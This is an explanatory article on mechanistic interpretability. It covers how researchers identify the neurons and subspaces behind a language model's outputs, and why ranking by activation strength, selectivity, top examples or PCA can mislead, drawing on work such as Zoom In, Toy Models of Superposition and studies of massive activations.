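# Mechanistic interpretability: finding the neurons and subspaces that produce a neural network's output

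## What mechanistic interpretability sets out to explain

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers look for the parts of the network that produce an output and try to show how those parts combine. This research is needed because nobody writes a network's rules by hand. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps governed by numbers called weights, which training adjusts over many examples until the outputs improve. Anyone who has the weights can inspect them, but a large language model has billions, with no labels to explain what each one does.

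After "The parents", a language model should score "are" above "is", and after "The parent" it should do the reverse. Some part of the model has to represent that the subject is plural, and some part has to use that information to raise the score of "are". Finding those parts is a small example of what mechanistic interpretability sets out to do.

### A layer as a sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, whose several attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately. Each block adds its result to the vector it receives, so the vector at any depth is the original token vector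 plus everything the blocks have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets all the layers pass information to one another. At the end, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, with higher logits for more probable tokens.

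The MLP block's contribution is itself a sum. The block contains n hidden units, the neurons. Neuron i multiplies the incoming vector x, entry by entry, with a fixed list of input weights kᵢ, adds up the products (this is the dot product, x · kᵢ), and applies a nonlinear function f. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, hᵢ = f(x · kᵢ), is the neuron's activation. Each neuron also has a fixed output vector wᵢ. Leaving aside constant terms, the block adds

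h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ

to the residual stream. A new input changes the activations, while the output vectors stay as training left them.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) used this equation to study neurons one at a time. The step from residual stream to logits is linear, apart from a rescaling, so each neuron's effect on a word can be calculated separately. If u is the final matrix's vector for that word, neuron i adds hᵢ × (u · wᵢ) to the word's logit. The factor in brackets is the same for every input, so each neuron has a fixed ranking of the vocabulary. One output vector in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, ranks "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top. Graduate students read the top thirty words for a sample of GPT-2's output vectors and could fit 37% of the words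 into a recognisable concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. Most of the words remained unexplained, although Geva and colleagues think that their annotators missed patterns.

A neuron's direct effect on a word's score is its activation multiplied by the effect of its output vector per unit of activation. This is the simplest reason why a strongly firing neuron may not matter to a given behaviour. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 and an output vector that raises the scores of "are" and "is" by half a point each per unit of activation. It adds five points to both words and leaves the gap between them unchanged. A second neuron, with an activation of 1, raises "are" by one point and lowers "is" by one, which widens the gap by two. This arithmetic leaves out indirect effects, which arise because whatever a neuron adds to the residual stream also alters what later layers compute.

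### Neurons with a gate

Most recent open models, including the Llama and Gemma families, use a more complicated unit. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe the common SwiGLU version. Each neuron has two input vectors, a gate vector g and a linear input vector v, and its activation is

h = Swish(g · x) × (v · x).

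Swish resembles ReLU in that it returns roughly its input when that is large and positive, and roughly zero when it is large and negative. In between, it dips slightly below zero. When g · x is large and positive, the activation has the same sign as v · x. It can therefore be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output vector from the residual stream. The sign of the activation is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both v and the output vector leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged.

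Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found that neuron 2069 in the layer-13 MLP of Google's Gemma 2B promotes plural verbs such as "are" and "were" and suppresses singular ones when its activation is positive. When its activation is negative, it does the opposite. In a dataset with as many singular subjects as plural ones, its activations could average close to zero, even though it contributes more to the choice of verb than any other neuron in its layer.

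### Directions, subspaces and the central question

The activations of a layer's n neurons form a vector in an n-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, say 0.6 of one and 0.8 of another. A single neuron is the special case where all the weight is on that neuron. A subspace contains every vector that can be made by combining a chosen set of directions, so one direction gives a line and two give a plane. Fifty neurons span a fifty-dimensional subspace aligned with their axes, but a subspace need not align with any neuron's axis.

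The residual stream also has directions and subspaces, but its axes have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. An MLP layer is different because its nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Researchers therefore call the neuron axes a privileged basis. It makes sense to ask whether a feature aligns with one of these axes, although it may not.

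Gemma's handling of plurals involves both a neuron and a subspace. Neuron 2069 responds to the output of an attention head in the same layer. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that this head encodes the subject's number in a one-dimensional subspace, with singular sentences at one end and plural sentences at the other. They identified the subspace's direction using English sentences, then used it to intervene on Spanish ones. Adding a multiple of the direction to the head's output made the model prefer plural verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting it did the reverse. The model's other top predictions hardly changed. They replicated the pattern in two other Gemma models, though the intervention had a weaker effect in one, and did not test other model families.

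Asking which neurons or which subspace produce a behaviour also requires choosing the inputs and a way to score the output. A dataset is a finite list of inputs sampled from a data distribution, which is a wider population such as all English sentences of a certain form, each with its own frequency. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", built from four sentence templates, with 300 pairs for finding the relevant neurons and 40 held back for testing them. It scores the output by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one.

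The central question is then which neurons, or which subspace, preserve the output measure across the dataset when everything else is fixed at its average value. Fixing a part at its average is one form of ablation, which means overwriting activations to see what changes. The whole network passes this test trivially, so the interesting answers are those with few neurons or a low-dimensional subspace. The behaviour should also disappear when the chosen parts are overwritten instead of the rest.

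*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), for example, describes 18 neurons and one attention head that carry subject-verb agreement in pythia-1b, a small open model. Some of the neurons that act on the final verb scores promote the correct form, and others seem to oppose it. This small set is nearly enough for the model to get the verb right, but it is not the only route. Another attention head and some neurons active at prepositions also carry information about grammatical number, so the paper does not present the set as the complete mechanism.

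The words "across the dataset" also matter. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) distinguish explaining a model's behaviour on one example from reasoning about the model more broadly, and they regard moving from the first to the second as a central difficulty. Neurons that determine the verb's form after "The parents" may not determine it after "The athlete that the managers like", and a good average score can hide this failure.

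### Where the programme came from

Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), he wanted to distinguish his group's work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's output. Scepticism about saliency maps was growing at the time. The term first appeared in public in a series of articles that began in March 2020 with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). Researchers working on language had been linking sentiment and syntax to individual neurons for some years, but the two communities had little contact at first.

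*Zoom In* makes three claims, which it describes as speculative. The first is that features, the properties of the input that a network represents, are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions in activation space. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, small subgraphs of the network that one can study and understand. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different models. Olah and colleagues compare these to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

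Their evidence came mostly from InceptionV1, an image classifier, and was strongest for neurons that detect curves. Images optimised to make such a neuron fire were full of curves. When the researchers rotated an image, the neuron gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started. They also set weights by hand to implement the curve-detecting procedure they believed they had found, and the handmade neurons largely mimicked the originals. Another neuron detects cars by combining windows at the top of its field of view with wheels at the bottom. They had only anecdotal evidence for the claim about different models.

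As research moved to language models, Elhage and colleagues in 2021 described the goal as reverse engineering a transformer's computations, much as a programmer might work back from a compiled program to readable source code, and the comparison has stuck. They studied only small transformers without MLP blocks, partly because they had had much less success with MLP neurons. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares the weights to a program's instructions and the activations to its memory. No one can check a program or a network on every possible input, but the code and the weights are finite descriptions that cover all of them. Reading a program also requires knowing which parts of memory hold which variables, so Olah argues that understanding a network requires splitting its activations into parts that make sense separately.

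It is still a hypothesis that networks split up in this way. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls this compositionality, lists it among the field's core assumptions, and describes formalising those assumptions as work for theorists. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that the obvious candidates for the pieces, such as neurons, weights and attention heads, often don't correspond to any clear function.

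### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

*Zoom In* describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues could find no property that these share, and they call such neurons polysemantic. These neurons make circuits hard to interpret, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections between meanings. In the layer after the car detector, the network has no neuron just for cars and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

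The proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in a network small enough to understand completely. The network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter vector Wx, then approximates the original list as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the matrix W and the constants b are learned in training. With five features and two dimensions, if the features are always active, the network stores the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. If each feature is usually zero, the network stores more than two, in overlapping directions.

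The drawback is that features interfere with one another. Five directions spaced evenly around a circle are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour. A negative constant in b followed by ReLU can cut a reading that small to zero. False readings can add up when two features are active at once, but this seldom happens when features are rare, which makes the interference worth accepting.

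If superposition is common in real networks, a list of neurons is often the wrong way to explain an output. Overwriting the neurons that share the car feature would also damage dog recognition, while removing the car direction would leave most of the information about dogs in place. This reasoning led many researchers to study directions and subspaces instead of neurons. But it extrapolates from toy models, and Elhage and colleagues, who built them, wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from them to real networks. Arora and colleagues have since disputed that neurons are a poor basis for circuits in language models.

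### Aims, and a missing definition

Some of the field's aims are scientific. Olah and colleagues wanted to study networks as a biologist studies organisms, making claims that an experiment could refute. Someone who understands a circuit, for example, should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights. The field also has engineering aims. Elhage and colleagues hoped to explain known safety problems and to anticipate those of models not yet built, since developers keep discovering unexpected abilities in models years after training them. Arora and colleagues want to expose reasoning steps that a model does not put into words, and to control its behaviour. Researchers can control a model's behaviour without fully understanding the model. Geva and colleagues cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half by increasing the contributions of just ten neurons, without explaining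 how the rest of the network produced toxic text.

The field has not agreed on what would count as success. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* notes in a footnote that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". The word "feature" also lacks an agreed definition. Defining a feature as a property that people can name excludes anything a network represents that people have no concept for, while defining it as any function of the input makes "car or cat" as much a feature as "car". Olah suggests that a feature might be anything that would have its own neuron if the network had enough neurons, but this is hard to check in the network being studied.

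*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts a strict standard from Ayonrinde and Jaburi: a valid explanation concerns the network itself, refers to real entities inside it, traces a continuous causal chain to the behaviour and makes predictions that could fail. Everyday usage is looser, and Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic", two technical and two that mostly indicate which community a researcher belongs to. The narrow technical meaning requires a causal claim about the network's internals, while the broad one covers any study of those internals. Under the broad meaning, a neuron whose activation depends on whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural counts as a finding, whether or not the model uses that neuron to choose the verb form.

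## Ranking neurons by how strongly they fire

The method that takes the least compute to look for the neurons behind a behaviour is to run the model, record every neuron's activation and sort the list. A researcher can do this for one input, or average each neuron's activation over a dataset and sort the averages. Gated neurons can have strongly negative activations, so it makes sense to sort them by absolute value.

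Researchers can also use the same recordings to rank inputs for a single neuron by how strongly they make it fire. If the top ten sentences all mention coffee, researchers might guess that the neuron detects coffee. With image models, they can also construct such an input by adjusting pixels until the neuron fires as strongly as possible. This technique, called activation maximisation, produced the curve-filled images in *Zoom In*.

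Methods that rank neurons by activation observe the network without changing anything inside it, and they score every neuron in one pass over the data. But they ignore each neuron's output vector, which matters just as much to the neuron's direct effect.

### A four-neuron example

In a simple example, a network has a layer of four neurons and outputs a single number. Each neuron's output vector is then a single output weight, and the network's output is the sum of the neurons' activations, each multiplied by its weight. The network receives two inputs, A and B.

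| Neuron | Activation on A | Activation on B | Output weight | Contribution on A | Contribution on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | −1 | −8 | −8 |
| Output | | | | 7 | 1 |

Neuron 2 ranks last by activation on input A, on input B and on average, but it is the only neuron that makes the output differ between the two inputs. Fixing the other three neurons at their averages leaves both outputs unchanged. Fixing neuron 2 at its average of 1 makes the output 4 on both inputs.

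Multiplying each activation by its output weight before sorting helps only partly. Neuron 1 drops to the bottom on input A, but neurons 3 and 4 now lead the ranking with contributions of 8 and −8, which cancel. Neuron 3 looks important on its own because setting it to zero would lower the output by 8. But the output would fall by 8 on both inputs, so the gap between the two outputs would still be 6. Neuron 2 stands out only when we compare contributions across the two inputs.

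The numbers in this example are invented, and real output weights may be less lopsided. Experiments on trained networks are needed to measure how often firing strength is misleading in practice.

### Selective neurons and important neurons

One obvious improvement is to rank neurons by how much their firing differs between kinds of input. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this idea on image classifiers. They borrowed a measure from neuroscience:

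selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is a unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation on all other classes. The score is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. If A and B were two classes, neuron 2 would score 1 and the other three would score 0, so selectivity would give the right answer in the example above.

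In real networks, the more selective units mostly did not matter more to the network's accuracy. Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the error on test images grew. (In their convolutional networks, a unit is a whole feature map, meaning one detector applied at every position in the image.) In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the increase in error was 0.095, close to none. In networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. The team concluded that studying highly selective units, or searching for the input that excites a unit most, may be misleading. They also noted that they had measured selectivity only for classes, not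 for features such as textures or parts of objects.

Three months later, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) argued that the choice of output measure explained much of this result. One unit in the paper's scene classifier responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. With 365 classes of equal size, losing one class entirely would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts its effect on overall accuracy, but found that it predicts the accuracy loss in the worst-affected class quite well. The total size of a unit's weights, which is measured without using activations, predicted both effects.

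They also removed units in groups, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing the top five reduced accuracy on that class by about 28% on average, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40%, while removing random units had almost no effect. So a class depends on a group of units, and selectivity is a reasonable way to find candidates for that group, as long as they are then tested.

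Later, *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) tested whether networks need selective units by changing the training objective to discourage selectivity. Removing one unit from a trained network cannot answer this question, and the paper notes that the result can mislead when other units carry the same information. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the experiment showed that networks don't need class selectivity and sometimes perform worse when they learn it. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class selectivity does play a role in the first epochs (passes through the training data). Some of the selectivity in a trained network may therefore be left over from early training.

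Selectivity scores also do little to distinguish the most selective neurons from one another. *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* (Bocini, 2025) examined ten neurons in CLIP, a model that links images with text. All ten scored almost exactly 1.00 on a selectivity measure, with a standard deviation of about 0.0002. Bocini also computed a combined score that included how much the model's output moved when a neuron's activation was set to zero or doubled, how stable the neuron was under image noise, and whether people recognised the concept. This score varied far more, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The sample was small, and Bocini chose the neurons for their high selectivity, so some bunching near the maximum was inevitable. But researchers are most tempted to use highly selective neurons like these as examples.

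### Top examples depend on the dataset

Another weakness of a list of top examples is that somebody has to choose where the examples come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran sentences from four collections through BERT, an early Google language model. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of the final layer's summary vector for each sentence, not units inside an MLP block.

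In each of three datasets, the sentences that made neuron 221 fire most strongly suggest a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings have nothing obvious in common. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they opened with a date and described an event, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. In a collection of novels, they showed characters handling objects, such as taking a document from a briefcase or a business card from a pocket.

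Bolukbasi and colleagues then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were top examples or random picks. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82% of those for randomly chosen directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly picked sentences. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. A convincing list of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a particular neuron or direction is special.

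The geometry of BERT's sentence vectors explains much of this. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, where similar sentences lie close together. The sentences farthest along almost any direction will therefore be similar to one another, but they will differ from one collection to the next.

Some directions kept their meaning across collections. The team sorted sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. This held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection and for 1.9% in all four. The 1.9% is far above chance, because a steady trend would appear at random in a single collection only 1.7% of the time. So BERT has directions with a general meaning, but a top-ten list is a poor way to find them.

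A partial remedy is to use varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, a corpus of many smaller datasets, and checked that each neuron's top prompts came from at least two of them. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron fired most strongly in only one kind of text.

The cutoff matters too, even within one dataset. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that when strong activations are rare, examples above a cutoff tend to cluster just above it. A small change in the cutoff can then replace many of the examples and suggest a different meaning. The paper demonstrates the effect in a two-dimensional toy setting. Activation maximisation needs no cutoff, but the images it produces often look unlike anything in the natural world.

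Even a perfect description of when a neuron fires would leave out its effect on the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" both for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two prompts have little in common, and an automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. The neuron's activation is negative on both prompts, so a list of its most positive activations would miss them.

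### Very large values that barely change

Neuron 1 in the example fires hardest and never varies. Real language models contain an extreme version of this, although researchers first found it in the residual stream, not in MLP neurons. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked at the roughly 40,000 numbers in the middle of LLaMA2-7B's residual stream for a short sentence. At most four were enormous, and the largest was around 2,000, about 10,000 times the median size. They always appeared on the same two axes, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

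Over 100 texts, the largest value averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, about 6% of the average. A value of median size varied far more relative to its size, averaging 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Sun and colleagues then overwrote the massive values in one layer. When they set these values to zero, the model's average accuracy on five multiple-choice and yes-or-no benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero did no harm. Setting the massive values to their averages barely changed accuracy, which went from 68.95% to 68.94%.

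The model's output depends on these numbers being large, but hardly on how they vary, so they act like a constant built into the network. They would top any ranking by strength, yet they explain almost nothing about why the model answers one prompt differently from another.

In the Llama and Qwen models studied in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), one or two early blocks, mainly MLP blocks, introduce these massive values. In LLaMA2-7B, the neurons responsible have a gate vector and a linear input vector that point in nearly the same direction. When the incoming vector lines up with that direction, both factors of the activation are large, and the activation grows with the square of the alignment. The neurons' output vectors also have unusually large entries on the affected axes. The trigger is mostly a token's position. In the seven models tested,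 at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive values when placed first in a text.

Near the end of the network, one or more blocks add values of about the same size and opposite sign, which cancel the massive values before the model computes its output. Neurons 3 and 4 cancel in the same way, but here the scale is much larger, and the blocks that cancel the values are dozens of layers after the ones that add them.

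Networks can also work well without such large activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports on Llama-style models trained from scratch for the study with different forms of normalisation, the step that rescales a vector before a block reads it. One variant reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 92 and predicted text as well as the standard design. In this case, the size of an activation depended more on a design choice than on what the model had to compute.

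Researchers still disagree about how the massive values arise. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B they emerge at a single layer, after which the affected token's vector has nearly the same length and direction whatever the input. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces them to one channel of the residual stream and its alignment with particular MLP weights. It also reports that an earlier 2026 explanation relies on a condition that holds in only a few models. Under either account, the largest values are close to constant, which is the finding that matters for ranking.

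### Keeping only the strongest neurons

Firing strength is much more useful for deciding which activations to ignore. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that runs on every token.

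For each token, the chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. The Goodfire team kept the 320 with the strongest activations, set the other 92.2% to zero and left the shared expert alone. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%.

A weakly active neuron adds only a small multiple of its output vector to the residual stream, so setting its activation to zero usually changes little. Neuron 2 in the four-neuron example was an exception because its output weight was 30 times that of neuron 1. Goodfire's result suggests that such exceptions have little combined effect on this model's predictions, at least on average.

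The filter also applies separately to each token. A neuron that is inactive on most text but fires strongly on a few words has a low average, so it would rank low over a whole dataset, but it passes Goodfire's filter on those words. According to Tigges and colleagues, neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which is a good reason to rank individual activations instead of averages.

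The sparsity figures above all come from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The follow-up allowed loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that they run every neuron on every token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still had to keep about 20 times as many.

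| Dense family | Model sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons matters for saving computation, but explaining a prediction depends on the number, and 286,000 neurons for one token is far too many for a person to examine. The circuit for subject-verb agreement in pythia-1b has 18 neurons, but it accounts for one narrow behaviour, while the filter has to preserve everything that helps to predict ordinary text.

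The follow-up also changes the figure for Goodfire's own model. The 7.8% figure leaves out the neurons in the shared expert, which all stay on. Counting them raises the share kept to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, including those in the shared expert, the model needed about 12% of them to stay within the same loss, which is still a small share and less than the largest Gemma 3 model needed.

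A second caveat is that expert neurons can look more selective than they are. Their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with one from a standard clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens beforehand. This may not be true of Goodfire's model, which inneratom-ai has not yet checked and whose router depends much less on what the token is.

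Average loss can also hide damage, as overall accuracy did with the bed unit. A rise of 2.9% could mean slightly worse predictions everywhere, or no change on 95% of tokens and a 58% rise on the other 5%, if those tokens started with typical losses. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalled that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Such situations may be rare or absent in the text used to measure the loss.

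Even if the filter lost nothing, it would not explain the neurons it keeps. The experiment shows that the model can do without the weak activations as a group while the strong ones are in place, but it doesn't show which of the 320 remaining neurons raised the score of a particular word, which lowered it, or which would have fired the same way on any other input. A filter that keeps the strongest three neurons would keep neurons 1, 3 and 4, which together give the same output on A and B. Besides filtering, Tigges and colleagues trace how individual neurons interact and test written descriptions of them. Arora and colleagues rank neurons by their estimated effect on the output instead of by activation.

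## Finding subspaces from patterns of activity

Ranking neurons by their individual scores can miss a feature that a layer represents weakly across many neurons. The same recordings also show which neurons' activations rise and fall together. If fifty neurons are each slightly more active for plural subjects than for singular ones, their shared pattern is a direction in activation space.

The standard tool is principal component analysis (PCA). Run the network on many inputs, record the layer's activation vector h for each one, and subtract the average vector μ from all of them. Then form the covariance matrix

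C = average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ,

which has a row and a column for every neuron. The entry for neurons i and j is positive if the two tend to exceed their averages on the same inputs, and the diagonal holds each neuron's own variance. The last step is to compute the eigenvectors of C, the directions v for which Cv = λv for some number λ. They lie at right angles to one another, and λ is the variance of the activations along v. The k eigenvectors with the largest λ are the leading principal components. No other k-dimensional subspace captures more of the variance.

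Subtracting the average fixes one fault of ranking by strength. In the four-neuron example, neurons 1, 3 and 4 never change, so the only nonzero entry of C is neuron 2's variance, and PCA picks out the right neuron. Massive activations are harder to remove, because pooling all token positions mixes them with ordinary values, which creates a lot of variance.

### High variance without influence

PCA uses no information about the output, so it can discard the neurons that determine it. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons. The first has variance 100 and an output weight of 0, and the second has variance 1 and an output weight of 1. Because they are uncorrelated, the leading component is the first neuron alone, which has 99% of the variance. If we keep only that component and fix the second neuron at its average, the output is the same on every input.

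A neuron's activation may have high variance only because of how its weights are scaled. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by ten and divide its output vector by ten, the network computes exactly the same function, but the variance of the neuron's activation becomes a hundred times larger.

*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives conditions under which principal components preserve the most information about the output. One condition is that the rest of the network preserves distances between activation vectors. The paper calls its assumptions extremely stringent. The two-neuron layer violates the distance condition, since inputs that produce very different activations on the loud neuron can give identical outputs.

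Something similar happens in a trained language model. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, cut the principal components of GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream, midway through the model, into eleven blocks. They replaced one block's values at a time with values from a prompt in which two names had traded places, and measured how far the model's preference between the names shifted. The 32 directions with the highest variance held about 78% of the variance but produced about 4% of the summed effect. Since 32 is also about 4% of 768, these directions mattered no more than average. (The sum is a rough yardstick, because blocks can interact.)

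### Weighting directions by influence

One remedy is to bring in gradients. Let y be the output measure, for example a logit difference, and let g be its gradient with respect to the layer's activations, which lists how fast y changes as each neuron's activation increases. Then replace the covariance matrix with

M = average of ggᵀ.

For a unit vector v, the value vᵀMv is the average of (g · v)², the squared rate at which y changes along v. The leading eigenvectors of M are therefore the directions to which the output is most sensitive. In the two-neuron layer, g is (0, 1) on every input, so the only nonzero entry of M is the one for the quiet neuron.

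Positive and negative gradients can cancel when we average g itself. For example, if the output were the square of the quiet neuron's activation q, the gradient would be 2q. Since q averages zero, the gradient also averages zero, but its square averages 4.

M on its own has the opposite problem to PCA, because it gives a high rank to a neuron with a large output weight even if that neuron's activation never changes. It makes sense to combine the two by dropping the directions that hardly vary and rescaling the rest to variance 1 before computing the gradients. A neuron with a standard deviation of 10 and a gradient of 0.05 then scores 0.5, compared with 1 for the quiet neuron. The choice of units also stops mattering, because multiplying an activation by a constant divides its gradient by the same constant.

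In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) built a method on this principle. They worked backwards from the output, using the directions already found in the next layer instead of a single output measure. They dropped any direction that barely varied or barely affected the next layer, and compared the result with plain PCA.

The method helped in small networks. In the middle layers of five transformers that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, about 14 of the principal components seemed irrelevant to the answer, compared with 3 of the new directions. The remaining directions were no easier to interpret than principal components, though. The gains were clearer in five small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The method found one direction per layer that separated animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread the distinction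 over several. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the activation along this direction to its average for the correct group, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. The rise shows that later layers use the direction, but it doesn't mean the network itself improved, because the intervention gives it part of the answer.

The method mostly failed in language models. The researchers tried it on GPT-2 Small and TinyStories-1M, a tiny model trained on children's stories. In many layers, the new directions interacted somewhat more sparsely than principal components, but they were no more interpretable. In GPT-2 Small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, and the first mainly distinguished the opening token from the others. The top examples for a later direction were mostly the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this didn't explain any of the direction's moderately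 strong activations. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect they were wrong to assume that a layer has no more features than dimensions, since superposition would make that false.

### Neurons against principal components in AlexNet

PCA can be a better starting point than single neurons, even though it can pick the wrong subspace. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) argue this for AlexNet, an early image classifier, in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*. They compared principal components with neurons on completeness (how fully an explanation reflects what the network does) and on how well people could understand them.

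Their first measure of completeness is the share of variance explained. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, 42 principal components explain 80% of the variance, while it takes the 2,782 highest-variance neurons to do the same. PCA always explains at least as much variance as the same number of neurons, because it chooses its directions to maximise this quantity, but the size of the gap shows that the layer's neurons are strongly correlated. The remaining variance can be spread over many components. In a later layer of AlexNet, *NISP* (2017) needed 2,234 of 4,096 components to reach 95%, and the two-neuron example shows that low-variance components may not be noise.

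The second measure is a better test. Dey and colleagues removed directions one after another, highest variance first, and tracked the network's accuracy. In most layers, removing principal components reduced accuracy more than removing neurons. But each leading component carries more variance than any one neuron, so removing it disturbs the layer more. The comparison also provides little evidence about the most influential neurons, which may not be those with the highest variance.

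The user study illustrated each neuron and each principal component with a row of pictures running from one end of its range to the other. Twenty-two participants saw two versions of each row, one in order and one shuffled, and had to pick the one that changed coherently. On average, they did better with principal components than with neurons in every layer, especially in one early layer and the first two fully connected ones. This is good evidence that people can see a progression along these directions. The task did not test the harder question of whether they could name the feature or predict the component's value on a new image.

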